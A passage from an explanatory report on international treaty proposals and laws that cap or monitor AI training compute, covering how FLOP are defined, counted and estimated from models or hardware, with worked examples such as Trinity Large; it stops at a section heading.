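# Turning a treaty limit on AI training compute into a monitored FLOP total, and simulating it

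## Training compute and the treaty limits proposed for it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers perform to produce an AI system. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit it. They reason that the systems they fear would take a great deal of computation to build, and that an outsider can count computation more easily than judge how dangerous a system is. The limit is a single number, but finding a state or company in breach of it first requires deciding which operations count, who is responsible for them, what period the limit covers, and how an inspector can check.

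### From chips to FLOP

The AI systems at issue are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on numerical settings called parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. To set them, a developer runs the model on data, measures its errors, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This process is called training, and a training run is any computation that adjusts a model's parameters. In pre-training, the first large-scale stage, a language model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training is any later training. It includes fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Inference is running the trained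 model, as when chips compute an answer to a user's question, and it does not change the parameters.

Training and inference both run on AI chips, which are processors that do many additions and multiplications at the same time. These chips work on floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, and adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation. FLOP always means a total count of these operations, like the distance a car has covered. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, which is a rate, like the car's speed. A treaty has to distinguish the two for its limit to be meaningful.

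The usual yardstick for speed is one particular chip, NVIDIA's H100, which can perform at most 989 trillion FLOP/s on numbers in 16-bit format. An "H100-equivalent" is that much capacity in any make of chip. Chips in real use fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data, and the share of the peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. The total for a run then follows from a multiplication:

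total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP (a million billion billion operations) in about 29 days.

### Why drafters limit compute and not capability

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text with commentary, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat of extinction. The treaty limits training compute, although Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, which is their underlying concern. They settled for compute because nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do before its developer has trained it. If tests showed that a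 trained model was dangerous, inspectors would have to police inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive controls.

A FLOP count avoids this timing problem because a developer has to choose the chips and the length of a run in advance, and can therefore estimate the total before the run begins. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as one of four reasons for such thresholds, adapted from a 2025 study by Erben and colleagues on the EU's AI Act. The second is that compute roughly tracks capability, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable when methods and data stay the same. The third is that outsiders can verify compute, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can find and watch. The fourth is that compute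 tracks cost. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a threshold near that level does not accidentally catch hobbyists.

A FLOP count is connected to danger only through its correlation with capability. The other three properties make the count convenient to regulate, and the correlation is the least reliable of the four. MIRI concedes that better data and algorithms often produce a stronger model with fewer FLOP, and that researchers know much less about the gains from compute in post-training and inference than in pre-training. The methods for counting FLOP also still have technical ambiguities.

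Scaling laws are empirical curves that relate pre-training FLOP to a model's average error in predicting text, but they do not make training compute a reliable guide to a model's abilities. A developer can train a few small models, fit the curve and forecast the error of a much larger one. The forecast holds only if algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and both are improving fast. Even with a correct forecast, a negotiator would not know whether the model could, say, carry out AI research on its own. That would require relating the error to a real ability, which MIRI regards as notoriously hard.

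A proposal that starts from capability has the same gap. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One of the measures OpenAI suggested, alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which expresses how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. It is the exponential of the prediction error that scaling laws forecast. Perplexity has one advantage over FLOP as a measure, because it falls when someone finds a more efficient training method, an improvement that a FLOP count does not register. However, an inspector would need access to the model itself and an agreed body of test text, and the link between perplexity and dangerous abilities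 would still be missing.

Arms control offers a precedent for limiting something measurable in place of the thing feared. Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons to hinder the development of larger warheads. A numerical limit also prevents disputes over qualitative wording.

### What a limit can attach to

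Among the four drafts that give figures, the most common limit is a cap on the total FLOP used in a single training run. This fits the concern closely, since each run produces a model. It is hard to monitor because the inspector has to know where one run ends and the next begins, and has to follow the computation for weeks or months to add it up.

A limit on processing speed restricts how many operations per second a set of chips may perform. It therefore also sets a minimum time for reaching any given total. Even running continuously, chips held to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s need a little over three years to perform 10²⁷ operations.

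Drafters can also limit cluster size, the number of connected chips that someone may hold outside inspected premises. Inspectors can check this by counting hardware, even if it is switched off. In the MIRI draft, any set of connected or co-located chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this figure to support their limits on training runs. With favourable settings (8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation), 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins in their draft, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the prohibition begins. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore easily exceed the monitoring threshold, but would need a long time to reach the prohibited level. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals.

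A treaty could instead limit the total FLOP that each company or state may use for training over a set period, such as twelve months. In a rolling window, the period always ends at the present moment, so old use drops out as new use comes in. None of the thresholds in the four drafts takes this form. The rolling window is a design to examine and is not yet in any treaty text.

A per-run limit does not restrict the number of runs. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a company could carry out fifty runs of 9 × 10²³ in a year and use 4.5 × 10²⁵ in all, 45 times the cap. Whether this matters depends on how much each run contributes to the next. Scher and colleagues address the problem with other measures, including advance approval for every run above 10²² FLOP and a ban on research into new training methods. A limit on total FLOP per period would bound the sum directly. It would also avoid some disputes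 about where a run begins and ends, but create new ones about whose total each operation counts toward.

Other proposals restrict research's share of compute or the kind of chips made, rather than a total or a speed. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) describes plans from the forecasting group AI Futures that would limit research to a share of a company's compute, often below 20%. The absolute amount of research compute could still grow as the company bought chips. Mint's opinion article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group, argues for what the group calls a hardwired pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training and instead make chips that can only run approved models, some with the model's parameters built into the circuit. Nobody would need to meter the new chips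 for training, because they could not practically be used for it, but older chips would still need monitoring until their owners retired them.

### The thresholds in four drafts

The draft agreements use two kinds of compute threshold. A cap is the amount of compute above which the agreement prohibits an activity. A reporting threshold is a lower amount above which the actor must declare the activity, obtain approval for it or submit to monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds numerical thresholds in four. The other four focus on verification methods and leave the thresholds open.

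The four proposals are the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The essay's eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, presents Aguirre's proposal for preventing people from building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. In the table below, the row for Scher and colleagues matches the text of their treaty. The other rows follow a compilation by Koopmanschap and Barten; Koopmanschap also co-wrote the Al Ramiah draft.

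| Draft | Cap per training run (FLOP) | Cap on post-training (FLOP) | Cap on speed (FLOP/s) | Reporting threshold per run (FLOP) | Reporting threshold for speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | none | 10²² | 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | none | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
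| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | none | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The proposed caps on a single training run differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about five times the cap in the MIRI draft, which would have banned the run. Under the other three proposals, the run would have fallen below every per-run threshold in the table, so its size alone would not have required a report. A run at the highest cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, would occupy 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for nearly ten months.

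Miotti and colleagues' speed cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s corresponds to about 10,000 H100 chips running at their 16-bit peak, and Aguirre's speed cap corresponds to about 100,000. Their reporting thresholds correspond to roughly 100 and 1,000 chips, respectively.

The consequences of crossing a reporting threshold differ between drafts. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre require the developer to get a licence. Miotti and colleagues also require one for post-training modifications that increase a model's capabilities, without setting a FLOP threshold for them. Scher and colleagues instead propose strict monitoring, with no report required below 10²² FLOP. Before a monitored run begins, the developer's government has to submit the training code, the training data and an estimate of total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China then have to approve the run in writing, on site, and either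 side can refuse. The treaty's technical body may later order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also grant exceptions, including above the cap, for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is a precaution rather than the result of a calculation. MIRI says nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible driver brakes. The cap is therefore below the compute used for frontier models in 2025, and DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded it. MIRI also expected such an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, while the compute needed for a given level of capability kept falling.

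Models that already exist stay legal under the draft. Between 50 and 100 of them had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have openly released the parameters of many of these models, so a ban on their use would be unenforceable. The draft therefore sets a separate cap on post-training, to stop anyone from turning an old, powerful model into a much stronger one.

A low cap restricts developers more and is also harder to monitor. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips running a 10²⁶ FLOP training run are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips running a 10²⁴ FLOP one, and acknowledges that clusters as small as 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. The drafts with higher caps make violations easier to detect but leave more risk that a dangerous model could be trained under the limit. Choosing between them depends on a judgement about danger, which measuring compute cannot provide.

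### Laws in force, and the politics of a cap

Some laws already impose duties on developers of models trained above a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its EU-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish information about each new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In the treaty drafts' terms, both laws set reporting thresholds with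 no cap above them. Both thresholds apply to the compute used to train a single model, however long training takes, and neither law limits the total compute a company may use in a year.

Governments have not come close to agreeing on a compute cap. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would exchange practices for testing models and communicate about serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).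 The concrete term Bessent named the next day was that people must stay involved in major military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of these reported terms limits compute. In Shenzhen Trump also said he opposed global regulation that could control the technology, while Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can bear (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Scher and colleagues had conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and proposed building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

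### Two stand-ins

An arrangement that starts with transparency would record compute before anyone had the power to restrict it, so it would rely on a monitored total in place of an enforced limit. Under an enforced limit, someone can stop the computation at the cap, such as an inspector who withholds approval or an authority that cuts the power. Under a monitored total, the other parties only learn how many FLOP an operator has used, perhaps days or weeks late. The total restrains the operator to the extent that it is accurate, arrives in time and leads to a response the operator wants to avoid.

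FLOP is itself a proxy for dangerous capability, even when the limit is perfectly enforced. This proxy can fail separately from the use of meter readings to track FLOP. If a laboratory finds a much more efficient training method, models may become dangerous while every meter reads correctly and every party stays below the cap. Even if negotiators choose exactly the right cap, an operator may exceed it before anyone reads the meter.

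## The unit: what counts as an operation and how a run is totalled

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP only works if two engineers who total the same training run get the same number. Even careful engineers can differ by a factor of two or more, partly because they use different conventions for what counts as one operation, which negotiators can settle in the treaty text. The rest of the difference comes from estimates of how much of the chips' capacity the run used, which someone has to measure.

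### What one operation is

Almost all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, in which the chip repeatedly multiplies an input by a parameter and adds the product to a running sum. AI chips do both steps in a single instruction, so an engineer could count them as one operation or two. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI systems, counts two because manufacturers usually do so in their speed figures. Some profilers (programs that tally a model's operations) count one. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would permit twice as much training if each pair of steps counted as one operation instead of two.

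The numbers also come in different lengths. A 32-bit number has 32 binary digits and is more precise than a 16-bit number, which is more precise than an 8-bit one. Chips process shorter numbers faster. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues report that speed roughly doubles each time the length is halved. They add that a developer using 32-bit numbers gets only a marginally better model than one performing the same number of operations with 16-bit numbers.

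That is an argument for counting every operation alike, whatever its bit length, because the number of operations tracks capability better than the number of bits does. Two sets of rules count this way: the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should estimate compute under the AI Act, and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

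Erben and colleagues count only the operations that the chip carries out, which matters when a model or chip skips part of the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The parameters that a given piece of text passes through are called active parameters. Some chips can also skip individual zeros, as in an NVIDIA scheme where half of the parameters are zero in a regular pattern. Manufacturers' data sheets often list a second, higher peak speed that assumes zero-skipping. If half the parameters are zero, that figure can be twice the ordinary one, and an inspector who used it for an ordinary run would double the total.

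Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory. Each training step has a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which works back from the error through the layers to find the adjustments. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the operations performed.

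The Frontier Model Forum leaves these repeats out because they save memory and do not make the model more capable. The Commission's guidelines also let developers omit them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) starts from the opposite rule, that all the compute a project uses should count. Omitting the repeats is better if the total is meant as a proxy for capability. Including them makes the total easier to audit, because an inspector who has measured a chip's total activity would otherwise have to find out how much of it was repetition.

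Operations are much harder to count for models that hardly multiply. BitNet, an experimental design with one-bit parameters, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations such a model actually performs, and suggest that the total could fall to about one thirty-eighth of the usual figure. However, they derive that ratio from energy use, where a conventional multiplication and addition together take 7.66 picojoules and BitNet's equivalent takes 0.20. If only the multiplications are removed, the number of operations falls by about half. The two results differ by a factor of 19, so before a developer trained such a model at scale, a treaty would have to specify whether it counts operations or energy.

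### The definition in the MIRI draft

Article II of the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues counts operations in two ways and uses the higher total. The first counts "equivalent operations to the half-precision floating-point (FP16) format", and the second counts "the total operations (in the format used)".

Scher and colleagues do not explain how to convert an operation in another format into its 16-bit equivalent. The natural reading is to scale by bit length, as they do when rating chips elsewhere in the article. An 8-bit operation would then count as half a 16-bit operation, and a 32-bit operation as two. The table applies this reading to a run of 10²⁴ operations.

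| Counting rule | Run in 8-bit | Run in 16-bit | Run in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit equivalents only | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Every operation counts once (European Commission, Frontier Model Forum) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Whichever is higher (Scher and colleagues) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |

Taking the higher figure closes a loophole. If only 16-bit equivalents counted, a developer could perform 2 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations under a cap of 10²⁴, with little loss in the quality of each. Counting each 32-bit operation as two is harder to defend, because the extra precision adds little to a model, but it should rarely matter. Large developers already do their matrix multiplications in shorter formats, and the steps they keep in 32-bit are a negligible share of the total.

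"Equivalent" could also refer to chip time, so that an operation counts as the number of 16-bit operations the chip could have done in the same time. The two readings give the same total only on chips that exactly double their speed when the numbers halve in length. On other chips, the same run could have a different total depending on the hardware. A conversion rule in an annex, such as bits divided by 16, would remove the problem.

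The draft also does not address recomputation. It bases FLOP on "the number of mathematical operations done", which, read literally, includes repeated operations. A developer who planned a run of 8 × 10²³ useful operations and repeated every forward pass would perform almost 1.07 × 10²⁴. The run would be prohibited under that reading but 20% below the cap under the Commission's method, which leaves out the repeated operations.

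### Units that measure capacity

The draft has two more units, the H100-equivalent and Total Processing Performance (TPP). Both rate what a chip could do at full speed. TPP is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × length in bits of the numbers multiplied

The factor of 2 counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and the speed must be the ordinary one, without zero-skipping. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second in 16-bit format. Doubling that gives 989 trillion FLOP/s, and multiplying 989 by the 16 bits gives a rating of 15,824. In 8-bit format the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the rating is again 1,978 × 8 = 15,824. Because the rating is the same in both formats, it is useful for comparing chips that specialise in different ones.

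The number 15,824 appears twice in Scher and colleagues with different meanings. It is the TPP of one H100, which is the chip's speed in trillions of FLOP/s multiplied by the 16 bits in each number, and it is also the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of FLOP/s. The TPP of that cluster is 253,184. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rounds the H100's speed to 990 trillion FLOP/s and so has 15,840 in both places. The difference is only a tenth of one percent, but a cluster rated at 15,830 trillion FLOP/s would need monitoring under the later text and not the earlier one. The later text also requires monitoring if a cluster's chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s.

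An unused H100 has the same rated capacity as one running at full load, so capacity sets only an upper limit on use. One H100 running at its 16-bit peak for a year would perform 3.1 × 10²² operations, or 1.2 × 10²² at 40% utilisation.

The ceiling depends on the number format, which the capacity units deliberately leave out. In 8-bit the same chip could perform up to 6.2 × 10²² operations in a year, and all of them would count under Article II. If a monitoring body knew only how many H100-equivalents a site held, and multiplied that number by 989 trillion operations per second and by the time elapsed, it would get half the true ceiling for 8-bit work.

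### Totalling a run from the model

Engineers rarely count operations one by one. The usual shortcut for a language model needs two numbers:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens in training, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass adds about four more, because it involves two calculations of about that size. As Epoch AI explains, one works out how the error depends on the parameter, and the other how the error depends on the layer's input, so that the computation can continue to the layer before. Updating the parameter adds almost nothing, because developers make one update for a large batch of tokens.

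D counts a token every time the developer uses it. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, the developer of a language model with 2.6 billion parameters passed 61 billion tokens through it 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion tokens, and the total is 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Length of training matters as much as model size. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, lists compute estimates for open models. Its estimate for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 400 billion parameters, roughly fifty times as many, but its estimate is lower, at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because only 13 billion parameters are active for each token and its developer used 17 trillion tokens. Both runs exceed the cap in the MIRI draft.

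The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those in attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the others around it. Attention takes more operations as texts get longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues consider this gap of about 6% small enough to ignore, but they recommend a fuller formula if developers start training mainly on texts above 100,000 tokens. Only about 5% of Llama's training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

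The formula fails for some other kinds of model. Many image models apply the same parameters repeatedly across a picture, so they perform far more operations than the parameter count implies. For these models, Epoch AI counts the connections between units instead of the parameters.

A developer may also freeze some parameters and train only the rest. A frozen parameter requires about four operations per token, because the computer doesn't calculate how to adjust it. Erben and colleagues give the total in this case as (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D. This is right only if "active" means the parameters that training adjusts, but in the sentence before the formula they use the word for the experts that a token passes through. With that meaning, the formula would give Trinity Large 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times too much.

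The largest errors arise when training involves more than one forward and one backward pass per example. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to train on it. A formula for the training step alone would miss more than 99% of the computation. Reinforcement learning for language models has the same problem, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can be trained on them. If the treaty counts that computation, the estimate needs a separate term for it.

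### Totalling a run from the hardware

The second method is the multiplication given earlier (chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds). If the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission has developers calculate each period separately and add the results. If a run uses several chip types, developers average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. The method counts all the work the chips did, including searches and generated attempts, so it does not depend on a correct description of the training process. Because it counts all this work together, it cannot be used to work out how many FLOP each part took.

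An inspector can count chips and hours, and can look up the chips' peak speed if the operator discloses the number format. Utilisation is harder to determine. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range for language models, so someone who knows nothing else about a run could be wrong by a factor of three. The uncertainty is much smaller for a well-documented run. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on clusters of H100s, a difference of 13% in the total.

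*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practitioner's guide, distinguishes two quantities that engineers call utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations in the 6 × N × D formula. Hardware FLOP utilisation counts everything the chip executed, including recomputation. If a developer repeats every forward pass, a run with a model utilisation of 30% has a hardware utilisation of 40%. The hardware figure fits the literal wording of Article II, and the model figure fits the Commission's rules. However, the Commission's formula uses the average percentage of GPU utilisation without specifying which kind.

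Engineers calculate model FLOP utilisation by dividing 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed during the run. If the hardware method multiplies this figure by peak speed and time, it returns 6 × N × D. So if an operator understates the number of tokens and supplies a utilisation figure based on the false number, the two estimates will agree exactly. The hardware method is an independent check only if utilisation is measured on the chips.

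*EngGPT2* (2026), the developer's report on a small open model, includes a hardware-based compute total for classification under the AI Act. Pre-training took about 235,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s, the generation before the H100. Each A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and average utilisation was about 21%, which gives 5.5 × 10²² FLOP for pre-training. The developer's total for all phases is 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Utilisation reached 31% in the most efficient stretches, and applying that figure to all of pre-training would give 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, 48% more than the average figure gives.

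Utilisation also varies between phases. The EngGPT2 developers report 4,000 chip-hours and 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for post-training, which implies a utilisation of only 8%. Using the pre-training average would have overstated post-training compute by a factor of more than 2.5. This would have barely changed the overall total because post-training was so short, but the MIRI draft caps post-training separately, so an error of that size would matter there.

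### Trinity Large, both ways

Trinity Large is a useful test because its developer, Arcee AI, has published figures for both methods. The model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* (2026) gives about 13 billion active parameters and more than 17 trillion tokens. The estimate from the model is therefore:

6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 17 × 10¹² ≈ 1.33 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, a later version of the model, lists 2,048 NVIDIA B300 chips, and NVIDIA gives the same number. Arcee told VentureBeat that pre-training took 33 days, which is 1.62 million chip-hours, or 5.84 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, if every chip ran throughout. VentureBeat describes the B300 as roughly twice as fast as the H100's generation. If that means a 16-bit peak of 1,978 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the cluster could have performed at most 1.16 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how the estimate depends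 on utilisation.

| Assumed utilisation | Total FLOP | Compared with the estimate from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 times |
| 11.5% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | equal |
| 20% | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 times |
| 30% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 times |
| 40% | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 times |
| 60% | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 times |

The two methods agree only if utilisation was 11.5%, well below the normal range. An inspector who used the 30% that Epoch AI suggests for large language models would have calculated a total more than two and a half times the estimate from the model. Some of the chips may have been idle for part of the 33 days, and "twice as fast" may not describe the peak speed. A higher peak would lower the implied utilisation further.

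The model's design probably explains part of the gap. Mixture-of-experts models use chip time to send tokens to the right experts, which the 6 × N × D formula does not count. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared such models with ordinary ones of matched size, language coverage and length of training. With 32 experts, training typically took 1.69 times as many chip-hours, and average utilisation fell from 35.7% to 22.0%. The experiments were small, totalling about 5,900 H100-hours across 101 runs, so the penalty at Trinity's scale could be larger or smaller. An inspector who applies a utilisation figure from an ordinary model to a mixture-of-experts model will overstate the total.

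On any figure in the table, Trinity Large exceeds the 10²⁴ cap in the MIRI draft and falls below the 10²⁵ threshold in the AI Act. The uncertainty matters more for a limit on total use over time. A company that ran this cluster all year would use 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 10% utilisation and 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 60%.

### Official methods and tolerances

The European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 are the closest thing to an official standard for this calculation. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the underlying obligations. Developers may use either method, or another of their own, if in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise numbers are hard to get, for example when a developer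 has to estimate the total before training ends.

A 30% margin in the total leaves little room for error in the utilisation figure. It allows an error of 12 percentage points for a run at 40% utilisation, and less than four for Trinity Large, which ran at 11.5%. The EngGPT2 developers would have exceeded that margin if they had used the utilisation from their best stretches instead of their average.

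The guidelines recommend 6 × N × D only for some large "dense" language models, in which every parameter is active. A footnote counts a model as large enough if it has many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. This test excludes nothing, since one twelfth of a 131,000-token text is about 11,000, and the smallest model among the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters. *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), which the guidelines cite for the formula, instead compares the text length with the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token. Widths run from a few thousand to tens of thousands, so that version of the test identifies the cases where attention matters.

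One of the Commission's examples shows how a guessed utilisation can mislead. "Model H" is an unnamed language model with a billion parameters and 370,000 hours of H100 time. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under 6 × N × D, that total would require about 108 trillion tokens, three times the 36 trillion of the next-highest language model on the list. With 36 trillion tokens, the total would be 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the utilisation 16%. Either the chips ran far below 50%, or they spent much of their time on something other than adjusting Model H's parameters, such as running a larger model to teach it.

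The Frontier Model Forum is stricter about shortcuts in the formula, accepting approximations such as ignoring the small operations between matrix multiplications only if together they change the total by less than 5%. The 5% limit covers only simplifications the developer knows about, not measurement errors, so it is not directly comparable with the Commission's 30%.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates. In 23 cases where developers had published enough to do both, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with wide variation. If the lower estimate were reported and the higher one were true, the error would be 40%, which is outside the Commission's margin. They propose averaging the two, but the main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product) and the annex uses the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller number.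 At a factor of 1.4 the choice hardly matters, since the means are 1.18 and 1.17 times the lower estimate. For Trinity Large with an assumed utilisation of 40%, the means are 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 2.1 × 10²⁴. Neither mean corrects the utilisation figure, which would be the source of the disagreement. A large gap is more useful as a reason to investigate, which Erben and colleagues also suggest.

If a regulator has to choose one method, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based one because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less. The model-based method requires the developer to disclose the model's design and the amount of data, which companies guard closely and rival states would presumably guard at least as closely. But when several jobs share a chip, software cannot measure the utilisation of each one separately, which complicates the hardware-based method. If the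 jobs use different number formats, Erben and colleagues would apply the peak speed of the shortest format to all of them, even though this may make the total too high. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so they would accept cluster-wide averages instead of a log from every chip.

Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave minor activities out of the detailed account if these add up to less than 20% of the total. They rounded that figure up from 18%, the difference between the geometric mean and the lower estimate in their typical case. If a treaty combined this allowance with the Commission's margin, the counted work could be 1.3 times the reported figure and the omitted work a fifth of the true total, so a developer could report a run of 10²⁴ FLOP as 6.2 × 10²³. Erben and colleagues consider errors on this scale acceptable because compute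 thresholds are usually factors of ten apart. That is reasonable for the AI Act, where crossing the threshold brings extra duties. Under a cap, developers have a reason to plan runs as close to the limit as possible, so a tolerance that large would in effect raise the limit.

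## Which work is counted, and against whose total

Two engineers who agree on the unit and the method can still report different totals for the same project if they disagree about which work to count. Suppose a company builds a language model in four steps. It begins a pre-training run and abandons it after 3 × 10²³ FLOP. It then spends 1 × 10²³ FLOP running an older model to write practice problems and solutions as synthetic data (training data that a model produces). The final pre-training run takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and reinforcement learning takes another 2 × 10²³. The four steps total 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

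If a treaty caps the compute behind a model at 10²⁴ FLOP, the company's compliance depends on the counting rule.

| What counts | Total FLOP | Within a cap of 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training only | 6 × 10²³ | yes |
| Final pre-training and reinforcement learning (Erben and colleagues) | 8 × 10²³ | yes |
| The same, plus private synthetic data (European Commission) | 9 × 10²³ | yes |
| Everything the project used | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | no |

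Drafters have reason to leave out work that did not improve a model, such as an abandoned training run, if they use FLOP to estimate how capable that model is. That reason doesn't apply if they want to limit how much training a company does, because abandoned runs also occupy chips.

### Work that adjusts the parameters

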